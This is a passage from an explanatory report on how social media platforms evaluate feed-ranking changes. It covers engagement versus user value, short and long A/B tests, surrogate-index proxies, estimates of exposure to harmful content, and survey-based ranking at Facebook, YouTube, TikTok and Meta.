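With w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the square root is about 1.025. Engagement rises by 1.4 × 0.9 / 1.025 = 1.23 SD and value by 1.4 × 0.3 / 1.025 = 0.41 SD. Compared with judging by engagement alone, the gain in engagement is about an eighth smaller, but value rises instead of falling. The next table shows the results for other correlations.

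| Correlation | Engagement only: engagement | Engagement only: value | Value at half weight: engagement | Value at half weight: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.40 | −0.70 | +1.21 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | +1.40 | −0.28 | +1.23 | +0.41 |
| 0 | +1.40 | 0.00 | +1.25 | +0.63 |
| +0.5 | +1.40 | +0.70 | +1.32 | +1.06 |

If engagement and value have a correlation of +0.5, a company that has never measured value still delivers a good deal of value. If the correlation is −0.5, the company reports the same rise in engagement but substantially reduces value. Cunningham, using a similar model, concludes that the weights given to two outcomes matter little when the outcomes are strongly positively correlated and a great deal when they are negatively correlated.

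These figures overstate the benefit of the mixed score, because they assume that the platform knows each post's value. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. If a prediction that weak, unrelated to engagement, replaces true value in the score and gets half the weight of engagement, average value still falls by about 0.13 SD when ρ = −0.2. This is better than −0.28 but far from +0.41.

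The same arithmetic applies to launches, with tested changes in place of posts. If effects on engagement and value are negatively correlated across changes, a company that launches the 20% of its changes with the largest effects on engagement will tend to lower value. That correlation may differ from the one across posts. For example, making videos load faster could raise both engagement and value without altering which posts anyone sees.

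### Is the correlation negative?

None of these models determines how large the correlation is on a real platform, or even whether it is positive or negative. The platform can't observe p, q and v in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and the bell-curve example assumes a value for the correlation, so it can only be estimated from data.

Many people who have seen company data think that engagement and quality are negatively related. Participants in a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised reported large negative correlations, especially for political and health content and for posts that had spread through long chains of sharing. In a 2019 internal analysis, Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on its own scale. Facebook also published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links each quarter in 2021 and 2022, and between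 60% and 80% of those items failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied the content.

Cunningham explains this by arguing that engagement captures only immediate appeal. If shops sold apples only on their looks, he writes, customers would get beautiful apples with little taste. A quick reaction is a fair test of a joke or a picture, but not of a factual claim, because the most intriguing claims may be false. Publishers add to the problem because honest ones choose their most clickable headlines from the true ones, while dishonest ones choose from every headline they can invent. As a result, false headlines are overrepresented among the most clickable. Readers learn to be suspicious of exciting headlines but can't reliably tell which ones are false.

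However, a correlation calculated only from the posts that users saw can be misleading. Take 100 candidate posts, with 25 in each combination of high or low engagement and high or low quality, so that the two are unrelated. The platform shows every post that has high engagement, high quality or both. Users see 50 high-engagement posts, half of them high quality, and 25 low-engagement posts, all of them high quality. Engagement and quality look negatively related among these posts only because the platform removed the 25 that had neither. Cunningham could not tell whether Facebook's 2019 analysis covered all available posts or only those that users saw.

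Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking also uses quality scores. In two such comparisons, the chronological feed had a larger share of low-quality or abusive posts, which could mean that ranking by engagement favors quality or only that the quality scores were working. A company could avoid both difficulties by having raters score a random sample of candidate posts before the ranking removes any, then showing the sampled posts to randomly chosen users.

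Outside researchers can study part of this by collecting everything people post. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed every post with a link to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than 10 million in total. They measured each site's quality using combined ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so that differences in popularity between users could not affect the result. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones. This held on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which doesn't rank by engagement, so ranking algorithms can't be the whole explanation. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total because people posted much more of it.

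The relationship is also very weak. A site rated 1 SD better got about 0.011 SD less engagement. If that were the correlation in the bell-curve example, ranking by engagement alone would lower quality by about 0.015 SD instead of 0.28. These figures may understate the problem, since a rating for a whole site doesn't distinguish its careful articles from its careless ones. Users might also share a link from a poor source only when the story is unusually striking, which would create the same kind of selection problem on a smaller scale.

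Results also depend on what counts as bad content. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts across six countries got fewer reactions than other news posts, contrary to the common claim that negativity drives engagement. Negative political news also got fewer comments, while negativity mostly did not affect sharing.

Cunningham separates low quality from what he calls sensitivity, which covers nudity, bad language, abuse, hate speech and fiercely partisan politics. Demoting clickbait usually helps retention and demoting sensitive posts often hurts it, so a company that adds retention to its launch measures would detect increases in clickbait but miss increases in abuse. Cunningham's text infers a positive relationship between sensitivity and retention, but the table in his appendix puts it at zero. Experiments in which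 retention falls after a platform demotes sensitive posts fit either view, because those posts are also more engaging than average.

The only public study he lists on this point is the experiment that hid toxic posts, where he suspected that the groups had different dropout rates. In a 2025 version of the paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that only 10.6% of participants left during the six weeks, with no significant difference between the groups. Hiding toxic content lowered a combined index of engagement by 0.054 SD.

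The same paper includes a survey experiment with 4,120 people that measured engagement and value separately. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a rise of 18%, although they earned nothing by doing so. To measure value, the researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the payment they wanted, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. A toxicity score that counts both hateful posts and posts with swearing therefore mixes content people would rather avoid with content they enjoy.

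Even content that looks plainly harmful may have some value to the person reading it. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the later trial that linked hiding toxic posts to worse anxiety and depression. In a comparison group, the software hid the same share of posts at random. That group showed no decline in mental health, so the harm did not come simply from having fewer posts to read. People with the toxicity filter became lonelier, perhaps because many of the hidden posts came from people they knew or from their own political side.

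A large platform could estimate the correlation that matters for its launches from its own tests. It would need to survey some users in each test and check, over several hundred tests, whether changes that raised engagement tended to raise or lower survey scores. No single survey would have to be conclusive. But the clicks and the survey answers should come from different users. If a treated group happens to contain more enthusiasts, it will click more and give happier answers, which would make the two measures look more closely aligned than they are.

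## What longer company trials show that short ones miss

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement can rise with every launch until users quit. Few tests on real platforms run long enough to show whether anything similar happens. In a handful that did, the results after months or years contradicted those after a few weeks.

### Trials that changed their verdict

Facebook tested its quality filters by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of the terms that push down low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues, citing an internal document from 2019, report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. The largest effects came from switching off two filters, one against clickbait and one against "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Based on the one-month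 results alone, a team would have had a good case for removing both.

Cunningham and colleagues do not report how large the later fall was. If Facebook kept improving the filters for everyone else during those two years, the final comparison reflected those improvements as well as the original difference between the groups.

YouTube had a similar experience when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, which it had noticed on users' home pages in 2015. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months, according to a YouTube executive whom Cunningham and colleagues cite from a 2017 book. In a later post about its recommendations, YouTube put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months and didn't mention the initial drop.

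An earlier change at YouTube is weaker evidence, because the public accounts describe no control group. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that recommendations would depend more on time watched and less on clicks. The old system had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. Views fell by 20% immediately, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long run. Some of the fall in views was probably good for users. Someone who used to open three misleading videos before finding the tennis highlights they wanted might now find them with one click instead of four.

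Facebook also tried sending people fewer notifications, keeping only those it judged relevant. Time spent fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the comparison group, according to Sigerson and colleagues. They also describe a test in which Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results. Those users at first put more effort into rewording their searches, which a company could mistake for engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

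Most tests don't reverse like this. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally thought reversals were rare, and overrepresented in published research because they make interesting stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. But the workshop participants named three areas where reversals are more common: pricing, aggressive money-making in games, and changes to signals of content quality or relevance. The last area includes most filters against bad content.

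Companies may also miss some reversals because they tend to stop tests that start badly. If a filter lowers engagement for the first three weeks but would raise it after three months, a team that stops the test in week two won't see the increase.

More often, an effect changes in size but not direction. When Pinterest put badges on its app to draw people back, daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. In a trial of advertising on the radio service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest trial that year with about 12 million users per group. It tested a ranking meant to show posts that people would save and come back to. The gain in return visits to saved posts was larger over seven days than on the same day.

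Shorter trials are still common even when retention is one of the outcomes. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a gain in retention from a seven-day test on a short-video platform.

### Why early results mislead

Some early reactions are due to novelty. People try a new feature because it is new, and one platform at the workshop throws away the first few days of data for this reason. Novelty can also make a good change look bad at first. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) gives the example of a music service that starts recommending less popular artists. Existing users may think the recommendations have got worse until they get to know the new artists.

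Other effects take months to appear because users learn slowly. A reader doesn't lose trust in a feed after one misleading headline. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search-advertising team measured this kind of learning. The team wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements gradually stop looking at advertisements altogether. An ordinary test run for several months didn't give a clear answer, because seasonal swings and changes to the system could be larger than the slow effect.

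Their first solution was to add a final period in which both groups saw the same advertisements. If people who had seen more advertisements for about three months now clicked less than the others, the difference had to come from what they had learned. This worked, but the team had to wait months for any result. So they added another group, newly selected each day, which saw the extra advertisements for that day only. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of page, but only the long-term group had had time to get used to it. The team could therefore measure the learning as it happened by comparing the two groups.

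People's willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google later cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reported benefits for both users and the business. Short tests could have supported showing more ads instead, since that brings in more money at first. The same design could measure how people learn to trust or distrust a feed.

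Daily users also respond slowly to ranking. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on this measure. If the effect follows the kind of curve that Google found, the share of it that has appeared after t days is:

share = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives 15% of the full effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. The number of users a test needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so detecting the effect on day 14 takes about 13 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

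The recommender system also learns during a test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

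Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When those people responded to the reminders, the system learned to recommend more celebrity videos and kept doing so after the campaign ended. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed that later effect.

### A changing mix of users

A test can mislead even if nobody learns anything, because it changes who stays. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that gives good recommendations to one group of users and poor ones to another. New users arrive every month. At the end of the month, each user leaves for good with probability:

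(1 − quality) × (1 − loyalty)

Quality is how good the recommendations are for a user's group. Loyalty is the user's tendency to stay for other reasons, which the system can't observe. In Ma's main example, quality is 0.75 for the well-served group and 0.25 for the badly served one. Loyalty is also either 0.75 or 0.25, and new users are split evenly among the four combinations of quality and loyalty.

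A new algorithm then raises quality for the badly served group from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to 0.70. The table applies Ma's formula to a service with a million newcomers a month.

| Months after launch | Well-served users (millions) | Badly served users (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 1.78 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 5.24 | 1.90 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 5.16 | 1.99 | 7.15 |
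| 7 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 7.11 |
| 12 | 4.75 | 2.30 | 7.05 |
| Long run | 4.49 | 2.37 | 6.86 |

The total number of users rises for two months, then falls, dropping just below its starting level in the seventh month and ending 3.5% lower. Badly served users come and go quickly, so better recommendations for them soon increase their number. Well-served users normally stay for a long time, so a slightly higher rate of leaving takes many months to noticeably reduce their number. Even a six-month test would show more users than at the start.

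Ma's result is theoretical, and it requires a change whose proportional gain in quality for the badly served group is more than nine times the loss for the other group. But a team could easily make such a change by trying to help the users it serves worst. It could also spot the problem early by looking at each group separately. In the first month, the overall share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, but among well-served users it rises from 9.4% to 11.1%.

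### Predicting the long run from early data

No company can run every test for two years, so most rely on a proxy, a measure they can observe now that predicts the outcome they care about. The simplest proxy is an early measurement of the same outcome, such as using daily users after two weeks to forecast daily users after six months. Sigerson and colleagues found that more elaborate proxies often predict no better.

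The best-known elaborate version is the surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang introduced. It combines several early measures into one forecast:

1. The company takes past users for whom it knows both their early behavior and the later outcome.
2. It fits a model that predicts the later outcome from the early behavior.
3. It applies the model to every user in both groups of a new test.
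4. It subtracts the comparison group's average prediction from the treated group's.

In an invented example, a company finds that it can predict how many days a user will be active in month six from the user's first two weeks:

predicted days = 4 + 0.8 × days active + 0.5 × hours watched

In a new test, a changed ranking raises days active by 0.1 and hours watched by 0.2. The estimated long-run effect is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18 extra days.

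This estimate is correct only if the early measures capture the whole effect of the change. Once the company knows how a user behaved in the first two weeks, also knowing which ranking the user saw must not improve the forecast. Statisticians call this condition surrogacy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) has to assume that a price discount affects later retention and revenue only through things the company observes early, such as how much customers read and pay.

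Suppose the new ranking gained its extra hours by promoting misleading headlines. Users slowly lose trust, which has no effect in the first two weeks but reduces activity by 0.3 days by month six. The true effect is then 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12 days, so the index has the wrong sign, and a larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

The forecast can also fail because the early measures and the later outcome share a cause. People with a lot of free time watch more now and will probably watch more in six months. A model fitted to past users counts some of that later watching as an effect of the early watching, so its weight of 0.5 per hour is too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even when the change being tested affects the later outcome only through the early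 measures.

The relationship between early and later behavior must also be the same in the old data and the new test, an assumption that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls comparability. Teams can break this assumption by trying to raise the early measure directly. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 the way it did before.

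Ranking changes pose a further problem because they are permanent and keep affecting users after the test ends. Two weeks of behavior therefore can't show their full effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by including the treatment itself in the forecast, alongside the early measures.

### Checking a proxy against past trials

A company can check how well a proxy works by applying it to old tests that ran for longer. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,098 changed versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict results over 63 days, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

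The index and the 63-day data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect over 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. But using the index would have identified only 65% of the versions that would have been launched based on the longer data. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing these improvements is acceptable because a company could make up for them by running about 53% more tests, and shorter tests leave room for many more than that.

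The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive. A team that assumed every change did nothing would have been right by this standard 79% of the time. The 95% also looks slightly too high. The index found about 86.5% of versions inconclusive and the longer data found 79%, so the two could have agreed on at most 92.5%. The outcome was an average over all 63 days, so it included the 14 days used to predict it. Two months is also short compared with Facebook's filter trial, in which the reversal appeared somewhere between one month and two years.

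Longer comparisons have been less encouraging. In a 21-month Pandora trial, forecasts from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues' participants therefore preferred to build proxies from past experiments by checking which early effects went with which later ones. Google's advertising team did this with its long-term studies and used the resulting model to judge new tests. The model uses the quality of advertisements to predict how users will react.

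Few companies have enough long trials to do the same. They need at least as many trials as the proxy has early measures. The trials they do have are also a biased selection, because teams stop tests with very bad early results. A proxy built from these trials is based mostly on changes that looked acceptable at the start, so it may work poorly for the harmful changes a company most needs to detect.

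### Asking people whether they will come back

To get an earlier sign of retention, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta surveyed users in *Retentive Relevance*. Right after a recommended video, they asked people how likely or unlikely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five possible answers. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked other users two better-known questions, about whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests.

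They then predicted whether each person would come back the next day to watch more than a minimal number of videos. A model that used the person's past and same-day activity was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%, but neither of the other two questions made a significant difference. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

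A single answer about one video is surprisingly informative, perhaps because it also reflects the person who gave it. Someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully answer "very likely" after almost any video. Such an answer would help predict who returns without showing that the video brought them back, although the model's data on past activity should account for some of this.

The A/B test is better evidence, because it changed what people saw. The team trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video. The ranking then moved a video up if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and down if it was below 38%. After 14 days, Bakhshi and colleagues found these differences from the existing ranking:

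| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper labels the changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage makes sense for that row. The effect on retention is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, which is only just distinguishable from zero. Reports and other complaints fell by much more. Some of the drop may come from the prediction model, which also uses signs of negative feedback as inputs.

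Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only next-day returns and a two-week test, which can't establish long-run value to users. The effects might fade, or they might grow, since daily users often respond slowly to ranking changes.

### Harm that doesn't make people leave

A longer trial would show whether people keep coming back. The company profits from return visits, but they don't show whether people are better off. Someone who opens an app forty times a day out of a habit they want to break adds forty sessions a day to the results. The sleep-reminder campaign would have passed a launch review based on retention, even though its purpose was to get people off the platform at night.

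YouTube has conceded a similar point about watch time. Its post on recommendations includes a first-person admission of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language, and states that "not all watchtime is equal". The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the company was developing a measure of "quality watch time", partly to answer criticism that its service was addictive, but had not yet settled how the measure would work.

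The known reversals mostly involve things that eventually put users off, such as clickbait, irrelevant notifications and too many advertisements. A longer test of retention won't reveal harm that never drives anyone away. If a filter protected the targets of abuse but lowered retention at both two weeks and two years, a company judging it by retention alone would reject it both times.

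## Company trials that also measured content exposure and user opinion

In some tests, companies have measured what users saw and what they thought of it, as well as engagement. Most of the public evidence comes from internal Facebook documents written between 2018 and 2022, many of which Frances Haugen disclosed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise dozens of them, usually giving one number and no margin of error. Since 2024, TikTok and Meta have also published trials. These describe the methods in more detail, but each reports a success by the team that wrote it.

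### Estimating what users saw

A company can't have people check every post its users see, so it typically starts with a random sample of views. Because it samples views and not posts, a post that a million people saw counts for far more than one that ten people saw. Human raters, or an AI model with written instructions, then label each sampled view. The share they label as harmful is the company's estimate of the share of all views that are of harmful posts.

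Having raters label views is expensive because harmful views are rare. If one view in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten harmful ones. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.16%. Detecting a 10% fall in an A/B test, from 0.10% to 0.09%, would require raters to label about 1.5 million views in each group.

Companies therefore also use classifiers, software that scores every view automatically. A classifier costs little per view, but its false alarms can outnumber the harmful views it catches. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 views are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 harmful views and 999 harmless ones, so only 7% of the flagged views are harmful. If a new ranking cuts harmful views by 10%, the number of flagged views falls by less than 1%, from 1,079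 to 1,071.

A company that knows both error rates can correct for them:

harmful share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in both groups, and a new ranking can change them. If the new ranking promotes war reporting, which the classifier often mistakes for gore, the flagged share will rise even though nobody sees more harmful content.

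The distortion is worse when the ranking uses the same classifier as the exposure measurement. A ranking that removed every flagged post would reduce measured exposure to zero, but the fifth of harmful views that the classifier misses would remain. A team can avoid this by measuring exposure with labels that the ranking does not use.

Human labels have problems too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that raters often disagree and that many of the categories are politically contested. Some participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop expected generative AI to make labeling cheaper and faster. Cheaper labels allow larger samples, but they don't remove consistent mistakes, such as a model repeatedly misclassifying sarcastic posts.

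### The most exposed users

Average exposure to harmful content, even when measured accurately, can fall while the most exposed users see more of it. The table gives an invented example in which everyone views the same number of posts.

| Share of views that are harmful | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 5% of users | 20% | 22% |
| Other 95% of users | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| All users | 1.48% | 1.29% |

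A team that looked only at the bottom row would report that exposure had fallen by an eighth.

Recommender systems can create this kind of concentration by themselves. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes a model developed at Facebook in which users' tastes drift slightly towards what they see. In simulations, users who already liked a rare kind of content got more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of what was available.

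The full paper, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, also reports a trial on live users. The team identified people who had a week in which more than 25% of the videos they saw probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1. Another 37,000 kept the ordinary ranking. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

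The trial needed a control group because people chosen for an extreme week tend to have a more ordinary one afterwards, whatever the company does. Interactions rose, although in Cunningham's experience demoting nudity and similar content often reduces engagement. People who got a quarter of their videos from one category may have been getting more of it than they wanted. But the team inferred this from their interactions rather than from a survey, and three weeks is too short to show whether they were more likely to stay.

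Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed training recommender systems to limit "unhealthy" recommendations to the users who receive the largest share of them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* explains that the method ranks users by the share of unhealthy items in their recommendations, averages that share among those at the top, and penalises the system for it. In the table above, the penalty would be based on the first row. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies the underlying measure as conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst cases. Singh and colleagues showed that the method could improve both the average and the worst cases.

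Cunningham and colleagues describe this work as a change to YouTube's recommender system that reduced unhealthy viewing among the most exposed 5% of users. The other two accounts describe a training method rather than a product launch, so the work is weak evidence of an effect on YouTube's viewers.

### Asking about a single post

A company has to decide which content is harmful before it can measure exposure to it. With an item-level survey, the company asks users about each item instead. In an interview by Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, points out that platforms can predict the survey answers with the same technology they use to predict clicks.

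Facebook announced in May 2019 that it would use predictions based on user surveys to favor links that people would find worth their time. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) reports that Facebook extended the method to photos and videos that August, and in July 2020 began using surveys, together with hides and reports, to predict which posts a particular person would not want to see.

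Two Facebook trials measured how using predictions of user opinion in ranking affected exposure to content. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In work described in a 2022 document, engineers predicted whether a user would dislike a post, partly from taps on the small X in its corner. Adding this prediction to the ranking cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. Survey answers also improved, by 3.3% for "worth your time", 3.9% for "helps to understand political issues" and 4.3% for "leads to useful political discussions".

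Misinformation fell even though people often rate it as worth their time. A post's place in the feed depends on how it compares with other posts, so misinformation can get good ratings and still move down if posts with similar engagement get better ones. Cunningham and colleagues give no engagement or retention figures for either trial, so it isn't clear how much the improvements reduced either, if at all.

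Taps on the X button are easier to collect than survey answers. People use the button more than most controls because it is on every post, but they still give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Some users also hide or report posts to hurt an opponent, so platforms have capped the influence of these signals. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the company chooses whom to ask.

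### Wording, missing answers and weak predictions

Small differences in survey wording change the results. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would anger other people. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A post doesn't have to be very good to be "worth your time", so the answers barely distinguish a good post from a very good one. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, on a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

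Survey answers are also sparse, and the people who give them aren't typical. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok approaches this problem. The company shows two surveys in its feed. One asks whether the user liked a recent video. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" can then choose reasons such as sexual, hateful or violent content. TikTok uses the answers to monitor the service, evaluate A/B tests and train a model for its ranking.

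The team found that some users were much more willing to answer than others. It therefore trained another model to predict the chance that a user would answer, and gave each answer a weight of 1 divided by that chance. In an invented example, TikTok shows a survey to 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones:

| | Keen users | Reluctant users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 200 | 20 | 220 |
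| "I like it" | 140 | 8 | 148 |
| Unweighted share who like the video | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Weight per answer | 5 | 50 | |
| Weighted share who like the video | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The weighted figure treats the two groups equally, but half of it now depends on 20 people. It is also accurate only if the reluctant users who answered feel the same as those who didn't. In an A/B test, the new ranking may also change who answers. If it annoys some people enough that they close the app before reaching the survey, the remaining answers will look better.

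The predictions are weak as well. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers. For a single post and user, this is little better than a guess, but it can still help over a whole feed. If a platform showed only the fifth of posts with the best predicted answers, the average actual answer would rise by about 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 SD, compared with 1.4 SD if it knew every answer in advance. No model could close this gap completely, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Several platforms also found that how well a model worked varied between subjects, such as cats and politics.

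A team that ranks posts by predicted answers should judge the trial by new answers from users. The average prediction will almost certainly go up even if users like the posts no more than before, because the ranking now favors posts with high predictions.

### Newer trials

In TikTok's trial, the share of new survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 2.06% after the company launched the survey model. Reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

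Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asked users of Facebook's short-video feed to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests indicated a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that matched users' interests, up from 45.4%.

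Meta then used the model's predictions in the ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of the platform's rules fell by only 0.34%. A question about interests measures something close to engagement, so it is unsurprising that both improved. It is also limited as a measure of harm, because a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still mislead them.

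*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports a seven-day test in which satisfied questionnaire answers, watch time and retention rose, and dissatisfied answers fell.

These results show that survey answers and engagement can improve together, but not how often they do, because companies rarely publish trials in which users were happier but the business did worse. The reported gains may also be too large. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this to the "winner's curse", in which the version a company picks as the best of many has probably benefited from luck as well as good design. A team can correct for this by choosing the winner with one part of its data and measuring the effect with the rest.

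### The "bad for the world" trials

Survey results and engagement figures conflicted in a series of Facebook trials that became public in November 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported the trials from an internal summary. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". According to an internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, this was especially true of the 1% or 2% of posts with the greatest reach.

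The team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and the feed demoted those posts. In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often, and executives watched this number of sessions closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote, and it tried a different approach.

In the next experiment, the feed demoted more posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than with the stronger version, but their sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved the weaker version.

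Recording a harm therefore didn't settle the decision, but it revealed a tradeoff that a test of sessions alone would have missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong version cut views of "bad for the world" posts by 30% and sessions by 0.2%, while the weak one cut those views by 10% and left sessions unchanged. A company that chose the weak version would be treating the further 20-percentage-point reduction in those views as worth less than 0.2% of sessions. Roose and colleagues did not report the real figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction Facebook gave up or how many sessions it kept.

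Facebook disputed that usage decides such cases. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the newspaper that no change to the feed was made "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to reporters had no authority over these decisions. This is compatible with the internal summary. The team gave the fall in sessions as its reason for trying something weaker, but other considerations may also have mattered.

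The early tests also don't show whether the fall would have lasted. Facebook's clickbait filters lowered activity after one month but raised it after two years. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years. A long holdout on the stronger version could have shown whether users came back. If they hadn't, the company would still have had to decide whether fewer harmful posts were worth fewer visits.

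Facebook did make that choice temporarily after the US election the same month. Employees showed Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely, and he agreed to give more weight to the company's scores for the quality of news publishers. The change made large mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep it, although its effect on time spent was unclear. Guy Rosen, who oversaw platform safety, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

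### Asking about experiences over a week

Questions about single posts can miss harm that depends on who is involved. A rater may see nothing wrong with a comment that its target recognises as the latest insult from a classmate. Cunningham and colleagues note that classifiers miss such cases partly because they lack information about the relationship between the two people.

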